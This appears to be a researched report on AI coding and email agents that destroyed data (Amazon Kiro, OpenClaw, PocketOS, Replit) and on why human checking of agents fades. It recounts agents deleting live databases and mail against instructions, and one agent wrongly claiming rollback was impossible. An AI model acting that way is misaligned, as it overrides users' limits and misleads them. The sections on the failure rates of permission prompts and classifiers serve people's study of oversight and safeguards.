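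The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon describes the outage as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's mainland China partition, a separately run part of its cloud. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon.

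Amazon calls the outage user error and blames a misconfigured role, but it does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. The two explanations are compatible. The agent could delete the environment only because the engineer's role allowed it, and a second person might have stopped the plan even with the role misconfigured.

Letting Kiro work without a second approval was a double standard if engineers normally needed one for their own changes, as the Financial Times reported. But Amazon says it added mandatory peer review for production access after the outage, which suggests that review had not been mandatory for everyone before. In that case, Kiro may have been held to the same loose standard as the engineers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can routinely get second approvals without a rule requiring them.

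The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

A similar argument broke out three weeks later over Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice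 president in charge, wrote that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. If so, some engineers were using the tools before the company had decided what checks the tools needed.

The causes described in the internal documents are more mixed. According to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report on them, Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger an outage on 2 March that showed shoppers wrong delivery times and lost 120,000 orders. The outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million orders and followed a change that somebody released without the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not link that change to AI, so the larger outage seems to have been an ordinary case of skipping a safeguard.

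Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. This defence is weaker than it may appear, because advice doesn't go through code review, so an engineer who acts on it without checking may bypass the safeguard designed for AI-written code. However, a colleague who had read the same wiki could have given the same bad advice, and people often act on colleagues' advice.

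The other disagreement is about what Amazon did next. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule and says the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't specify which.

Reports that Amazon tightened its safeguards more broadly don't depend on that rule. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers need extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks before changing these systems. NDTV reports that two people must review each change. As described, the restrictions are based on a system's importance and also cover code written by humans, which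 is consistent with Amazon's denial of an AI-specific rule.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. The agent could still delete mail, and her instruction was apparently the only safeguard against it.

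Yue, a Meta executive, first tried the OpenClaw agent on a low-stakes test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. This gained her trust, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected her main inbox, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

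Yue did use one ordinary safeguard, a trial on a test inbox, but that inbox held much less mail than her real one. Dataconomy reports that the larger volume triggered a technical process that removed her safety constraints. Weeks of success on the test inbox were therefore poor evidence that the agent would work safely on the real one.

The missing safeguard was a limit on the agent's permissions. If it had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Yue also lacked a reliable way to stop the agent remotely.

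The basic facts come from Yue's own posts and seem undisputed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reader who asked whether she had been deliberately testing the agent. Since the emails were her own, she may also have accepted a risk she would not have taken with customers' data. Her case is evidence that expertise in AI safety doesn't guarantee caution, but it is weak evidence of how she would protect a system at work.

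### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account of the incident is his own post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that some customers had subscribed for five years, so the business was well established, but he doesn't describe his own engineering experience. His company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He stresses that this was an expensive flagship model and that the project's settings included explicit safety rules.

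The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted his data. He says he didn't know it could also delete stored data.

The agent used that token to delete the volume (a unit of storage) that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they were lost too, and the latest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars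 and emails.

The missing safeguards included a token with only the access it needed, a confirmation step or delay before deletion, and a recent backup kept somewhere else. PocketOS did have a separate test environment, but that offered little protection once the agent could reach a key to the live system.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because one for managing the live project's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

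The lasting damage was smaller than Crane first feared. Railway says it keeps separate offsite backups and that it recovered all the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane also confirmed the recovery. Deletions made by hand on Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay, and Railway has since added one to deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use.

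On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway user deleted the wrong volume with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the forum post about the incident, does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The lack of a delay before deletion therefore put anyone who used the API at risk, not just those using AI agents.

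But someone who gives an agent the same access as a human colleague may need stronger safeguards to get the same protection. The forum user meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for any deletion. A colleague working on a test environment would probably have asked about the mismatched credentials before trying a key from an unrelated file.

### Replit, July 2025

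Jason Lemkin is a technology entrepreneur who founded SaaStr, a community for the business software industry. He was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, an online platform for making software. According to SaaStr, he was working without a developer. So he was an experienced executive, but he wasn't following an engineering team's usual routine.

The agent had direct access to the live database, because Replit then used a single database for both testing and real data. SaaStr says its team had never imagined this. After nine days of work, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changing the system, and given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce it.

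Lemkin then nearly gave up on recovering the data because the agent told him a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered databases. Lemkin eventually recovered the data himself. His initial reliance on the agent's answer is an example of automation bias, and it came just after the agent had given him a strong reason to doubt what it said. He told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the answer.

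Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's *Development and production databases* now says every app on the platform has two databases. Engineers separated test data from live data long before AI agents existed, so the missing safeguard was an ordinary one.

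### Comparing the incidents

| | Amazon Kiro | Yue | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | AWS engineers, experience unknown | Director of alignment at Meta | Founder of a software company | Entrepreneur working without a developer |
| Agent could reach | A live AWS system | Her main inbox, with power to delete | A token that could delete live data | The live database |
| Main safeguard missing | Second approval; correctly limited role | Permission limit; remote stop | Limited token; deletion delay; separate recent backup | Separate test and live databases |
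| Damage | 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer | More than 200 emails deleted | Live database deleted, later recovered | Over 2,400 records deleted, later recovered |
| Dispute | Amazon blames user error, not AI | Little dispute about the facts | Founder and Railway disagree about tokens and backups | Little dispute; Replit accepted fault |

In all four incidents, the agent had more access than its task required. Yue, Crane and Lemkin had also given their agents written instructions that should have prevented the damage. They cared about the risk, but instructions alone are a weak safeguard.

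The incidents also differ in how much people knew about the gaps. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and Lemkin's team didn't know that test and live data shared a database. They assumed the safeguards existed and didn't check, which is careless but different from knowingly holding an AI tool to a lower standard. Yue's choice seems more deliberate, since she connected an agent that could delete mail and told it not to.

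A fifth case fits the idea of a relaxed standard better. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation wrongly treated the live system as safe to delete and erased it, including a database with years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent", and that by letting it both make and carry out the changes, he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. By his own account, he dropped safeguards because an agent was doing the work, but this is only one person on one project.

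### The limits of incident reports

An agent can destroy live data only if no safeguard stops it, so every such incident involves at least one missing or failed safeguard. Finding one in all four cases is no evidence that people are unusually lax with AI, because four accidents caused by human engineers would also have involved one. Incident reports are more useful for identifying which safeguard was missing and whether it would have worked. At PocketOS, a token that could not delete volumes would have blocked the agent's command.

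Incident reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many people give agents similar access without losing anything. If 10,000 companies gave agents such access and four lost data in a year, the yearly risk would be 1 in 2,500 for each company. If a million did, it would be 1 in 250,000. Companies also have little reason to publicise cases where a permission prompt stopped a deletion. Quinn criticises Amazon but doesn't think its outages are unusually frequent or severe. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon says it has no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools. Amazon sells such tools, so that statement deserves some caution.

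Publicity distorts the sample as well. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc, while the forum post about the earlier Railway deletion received a single reply. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue became the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and much of the interest came from her job. A beginner who lost 200 emails would have attracted far less attention. Well-known incidents will therefore overrepresent prominent people and AI agents, so they can't establish that experts are more careless than beginners or that agents cause more damage than people do.

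These accounts need careful reading because Crane wrote his while his customers were still in trouble and after contacting lawyers, and Amazon, Railway and Replit all had products to defend. Incident databases may add little. For example, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) has a summary, marked as AI-generated, that describes a malfunction but omits the permissions Yue had given the agent.

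The agents' own explanations are even weaker evidence. Crane presents the agent's written "confession" as an admission on the record, but an LLM asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. Such text can be wrong even about simple facts, as the Replit agent's statement about rollback was. Command logs and permission lists are better evidence.

Reports like these also rarely show whether a person would have faced stricter safeguards. The Financial Times says that a second approval was normal at Amazon, but the company's later rule makes this uncertain. Anyone who found Crane's token could have deleted his database, and any human developer on Lemkin's Replit project would have worked with the same shared database. Yue might well give a new human assistant the power to delete mail too. Answering the question would require records of the permissions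 that the same companies give agents, conventional scripts and new employees for similar work.

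## Why does checking fade while a tool keeps working?

People tend to check a tool less the longer it works well, because their attention is limited and checking good output seems to achieve nothing. This is called automation complacency, and it can make people less strict with an AI tool in practice while their stated standard stays the same. Flight-simulator experiments support this effect, and recent data on coding agents are consistent with it, though some of the decline in checking may be reasonable.

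### How attention drifts away from a reliable tool

Suppose the engineer at the online shop runs a coding agent while she answers bug reports. On the first day she reads every command before approving it. All of them are harmless, so reading them feels like a waste of time when she has bug reports to answer. By the second week she only glances at each permission prompt before she clicks. Then the agent proposes a command that would delete the orders table. It looks much like the 300 commands before it, and she approves it. She had shifted her attention to the work where it had recently been useful, without ever deciding that the agent was infallible.

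Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced this effect in a laboratory (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than people with changing reliability.

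When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not. Complacency therefore seems to depend on people having other work to attend to. It may also depend on how predictable the tool is, and not only on how good it is, since some of the participants with constant reliability had a tool that was consistently poor.

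An LLM's answers vary in quality, which might help keep people alert, but permission prompts look alike and nearly all of them are harmless. They also interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

Parasuraman later reviewed the research with Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the tool's wrong advice. Whether these errors happen depends on the person, the situation and the tool together. The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. If that holds for coding agents, reminding engineers to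 stay vigilant will not help much.

### What developers say about permission prompts

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading files that contain passwords or running destructive commands, and found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review.

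Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This fits the attention account. A developer pays attention to the code because she wants it from the agent, while an approval prompt only delays it. She may read all 200 lines of a refund fix and still not look closely at the command the agent ran to test it.

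Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, because developers who give their agents more freedom may run into more problems.

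That survey asked about habits at one moment, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked how they had changed over time. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own carelessness. Another question found that 47.7% read requests carefully and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

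However, 76.6% of the same people said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. It is sensible to read a request to delete files more closely than a request to list them, but this only works if people notice which kind of request they are looking at, and someone who approves by habit may not.

### Anthropic's data on Claude Code

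The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company's coding agent would stop asking people to approve each action. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, lets safe actions run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules covered every command that starts a Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. OpenAI, which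 makes the competing agent Codex, found in its internal traffic that a "sizable minority" of users had the same kind of rule.

These approval records can't show what anyone would do with a dangerous command. Anthropic tested that separately by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

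Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

### How much the tester study shows

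The fall from 17% to 5% looks like complacency developing within a single session, but it may partly reflect which testers saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If testers who approved quickly got through more prompts before it appeared, the late group would contain more careless people from the start.

Fading vigilance also can't explain most of the failures. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the study, before repeated prompts could have reduced their attention much. They may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, or never have read prompts at all. Some may have read the command without understanding it.

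Poor approval prompts could be part of the problem in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports about AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt whether it is dangerous. This matters less for the tester study, where Anthropic describes the command as clearly dangerous.

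The testers had little reason to study each prompt. They were paid for coding work, and they were not guarding their own systems, so a wrong click could not lose them a customer's data. An engineer at a terminal connected to her company's live database would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, while most real users don't expect anyone to look at their clicks. The 13.6% is therefore evidence that people can miss obvious dangers at a very high rate, but a poor estimate of how often engineers miss them at work.

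People supervise AI tools better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

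That is more than four times the testers' rate, even though Yan's participants had less technical knowledge. But their task was easier in several ways. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the prompts described them in plain language. Participants spent less than two and a half minutes on the whole day and had no coding to do at the same time. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful, and 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This comparison can't isolate one cause, but it fits the laboratory finding that people monitor well when monitoring is their main task.

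The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still reads the figure as a sign of reflexive clicking. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read plans, but it doesn't prove that they approve commands carelessly. A user can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, but she rarely has any reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

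Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

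All of this supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. Auto mode lets its agent work for longer without stopping, and the company says that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, and that switching is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking for confirmation does not keep people safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

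### Reviewers who see many AI pull requests

Code review allows a test on real projects with real consequences. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the same AIDev dataset as Duma and colleagues to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

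The reviewers did not all move in the same direction. While 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

In January 2025, reviewers in these repositories approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about 10 percentage points higher than for human ones, partly because the rate for human code had fallen, so general leniency doesn't seem to explain the trend. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. This is the best evidence so far that people can become more lenient with AI code than with a colleague's. The labelling experiments did not find this, but they measured people at a single moment. Still, the Microsoft engineers in the largest experiment were already used to AI code and treated code the same under either label.

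Better code could produce the same trend, since reviewers should approve more work when it contains fewer mistakes. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habituation is the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That is suggestive, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues also argue that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, but the two are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. Data on how many bugs the later approvals let through would help to decide between the explanations.

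### What a clean record justifies

Checking a tool less as it proves reliable can be justified. How much less depends on how strong the evidence from its track record is, and that evidence is often weaker than people think.

Suppose the engineer's agent has carried out 300 actions without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of such a run would be at most about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). She can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but she can't rule out a rate close to it. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the plausible upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

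At a failure rate of 1%, she should expect about three failures in the next 300 actions. That may be fine if a failure means a misspelled comment, but not if it means deleting the orders table. She would need 3,000 actions without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that every action carries the same risk, which is rarely true of agents' actions. Three hundred successful file edits provide little evidence that the agent's first change to a live database will be safe, just as weeks of success on Summer Yue's small test inbox provided little evidence about how the agent would handle her real one. An update to the underlying model can also make the agent's past record less relevant.

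Complacency also weakens the evidence that a tool is reliable, because an action only counts as clean if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose the engineer looked closely at the first 100 actions and approved the other 200 with little checking. For silent defects, she has only 100 clean trials, so the upper limit on the defect rate is 3%. Her confidence may keep growing as the later actions seem to go well, but she learns almost nothing more about silent defects from them.

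### A year of permission prompts

A developer who sees 100 prompts on each of 250 working days answers 25,000 a year. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, that would be 25 dangerous commands a year. The 1-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | about 1 | about 24 |
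| 13.6% (all testers) | about 3 | about 22 |
| 50% (a hypothetical, much more careful owner) | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |
| 89% (auto mode in the tester study) | about 22 | about 3 |

Even if people guarding their own systems were more careful than the testers and caught half of the dangerous commands, they would still miss about four times as many as auto mode's classifier. The classifier might catch fewer in practice, but at the 17% miss rate Anthropic reported in March, it would still catch about 21 of the 25. It would also block some harmless commands, about 100 a year here at March's rate of 0.4%, but the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

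The example also shows why careful reading is hard to sustain. At ten seconds a prompt, the developer would spend nearly 70 hours a year reading, or almost three hours for each dangerous command, and would find nothing for weeks at a time. Few people would keep that up. Someone who clicks through the prompts out of habit is reacting much as people do to repeated browser warnings.

Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They might give those reviews more attention if they saw fewer trivial prompts, but fewer prompts didn't improve decisions in Yan's experiment. In one version, a model handled eight of the harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too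 far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to decide on all 18 actions. A session that short may not cause enough fatigue to matter, so removing prompts could still help people who face 100 a day.

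## Why does polished output get less scrutiny?

Good presentation can make people check less carefully from the first answer, before they have formed a habit of approving. Ease of reading by itself seems to have only a small effect on what people believe. The larger problem is probably that tidy, well-explained work used to be a fair sign of care, whereas an LLM produces it whether or not the content is right. The evidence for this is stronger for text than for code.

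### Ease of reading and judged truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the fluency heuristic by asking 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easier ones more often. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so legibility alone had changed their answers.

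Ten years later, a review by Alter and Oppenheimer concluded that fluency influences judgments in the same way whatever its source. If so, neat formatting should make code seem more correct, just as a readable colour made statements seem truer. Vogel, Silva and colleagues dispute the review's conclusion in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (2020). In their first experiment, participants rated trivia statements on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". High contrast between text and background raised the average rating from 4.26 to 4.36. Reading a paraphrase of the statement earlier raised it from 4.09 to 4.52, about four times as much.

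Even the small effect of contrast is in doubt. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which contrast had no effect on truth judgments, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

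Attractive formatting therefore probably explains little of the lax checking. Repetition is a likelier cause, because an agent's pull request may repeat a claim in its description, a comment and a test name. A reviewer who has read three times that the code refunds what the customer paid may find this more believable without having more evidence for it. This is an extrapolation from trivia experiments, and the effect may be weaker in code review, because a reviewer can run the code, and Vogel and colleagues suggest that people rely less on a weak cue when they have a better one. Hurrying may not strengthen the effect, since *Judging fast and slow* (2021) found that the tendency to believe easily processed statements did not grow under time pressure.

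Code that really is simple probably gets better review, since reviewers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Polish is dangerous when it makes code feel simple without making its logic easier to check.

### Polish as a sign of care

It takes a person time to add comments, a tidy structure and a full explanation. Someone who rushed the logic has often rushed these too, so it is reasonable to check a colleague's untidy work more closely. An LLM easily adds them to wrong answers as well as right ones.

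Suppose a colleague and an LLM each write 100 changes to the refund code, and each gets 20 of them wrong. The colleague's work is tidy in 60 of the 80 correct changes but in only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The LLM's work is tidy in 76 of the correct changes and 19 of the wrong ones. A busy reviewer closely reads only the untidy changes. She reads 35 of the colleague's changes and could catch 15 of the 20 errors, but she reads only 5 of the LLM's changes and could catch only one error. This invented example shows how a reviewer could apply the same rule to both authors and get far less protection from it when the author is an LLM.

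The best evidence that this cue is no longer reliable comes from scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers probably written with an LLM's help, and measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers from 2023 onwards, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if the paper showed no signs of LLM use, but a lower chance if it did.

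Complex prose is harder to read, so this result concerns signs of effort rather than fluency. It is also only a correlation, and researchers with weak results may have relied more on LLMs for elaborate language. The detection method misses authors who heavily edited an LLM's text. The data end in June 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

Polish seems to mislead experts less once they are reading closely. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in expert referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Among the LLM-assisted papers, those with more elaborate language scored lower. Referees can judge a paper by its methods and results as well as its prose. Polish may still have helped some weak papers, which could have scored even lower in plain language. But the risk is probably greatest when people use polish to decide what to read closely,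 as the busy reviewer did.

### Explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States an LLM's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For 179 of these people, answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length for GPT-3.5, one of the models used, was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Participants were more confident that an answer was correct when it had a short explanation than when it had none, and most confident when it had a long one.

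Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had few ways to check an explanation. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing GPT-3.5's answer, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. An engineer reading an explanation of her own refund code has more knowledge to check it against. Presentation can also help people judge an answer. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and they distinguished right from wrong answers better when such wording matched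 the model's internal confidence.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 34 programmers, about half of whom worked as developers. Each programmer reviewed nine real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Some recommendations came without reasons, some with a list of reasons averaging 320 words, and some with that list plus notes on particular lines of code, which averaged another 473 words.

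| Form of the AI's advice | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| With reasons and detailed notes | 3.99 | 77% |

The programmers probably didn't read all of the text that made them trust the AI. At 250 words a minute, the reasons and notes together would take more than three minutes to read, but the median review with both took 130 seconds, including the time spent on the code. However, detailed notes also gave people something to object to. One participant rejected the AI's recommendation after noticing that the AI's argument contradicted it. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% fits this explanation, though it could be due to chance.

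The AI's recommendations always matched what the project had decided, so following them more often made the programmers more accurate by that measure. The experiment can't show whether explanations would also persuade programmers to follow bad advice.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Assertions are statements that must hold at a given point in a program, such as "the refund is never negative". The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were similarly confident in both cases, so their confidence was little help in spotting errors. The experiment covered only LLM-written assertions, and programmers might judge human-written ones just as badly.

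Like the developers in Sonar's survey, respondents at all levels of experience in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) recognised that AI code can look correct while hiding deeper issues. But a reviewer who knows this still has to work out which tidy function is faulty.

### Confidence in insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early finding on overconfidence. In the study, 47 students and professionals worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

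Other results are more mixed, including two summarised by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that GitHub Copilot improved security, but only on the more complex problems.

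Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers, who each completed one Java task with Copilot and another without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, yet most developers believed theirs were. They recognised their code was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. The difference was in the same direction as Perry's result but was not statistically significant.

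If AI makes developers more confident, working code may be part of the reason. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. A program that runs seems finished, even if it stores passwords where an attacker can read them. These studies suggest that developers overestimate the security of their own code with or without AI, so Perry's finding no longer supports a general claim that AI makes them much more overconfident.

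### A tidy function with a silent defect

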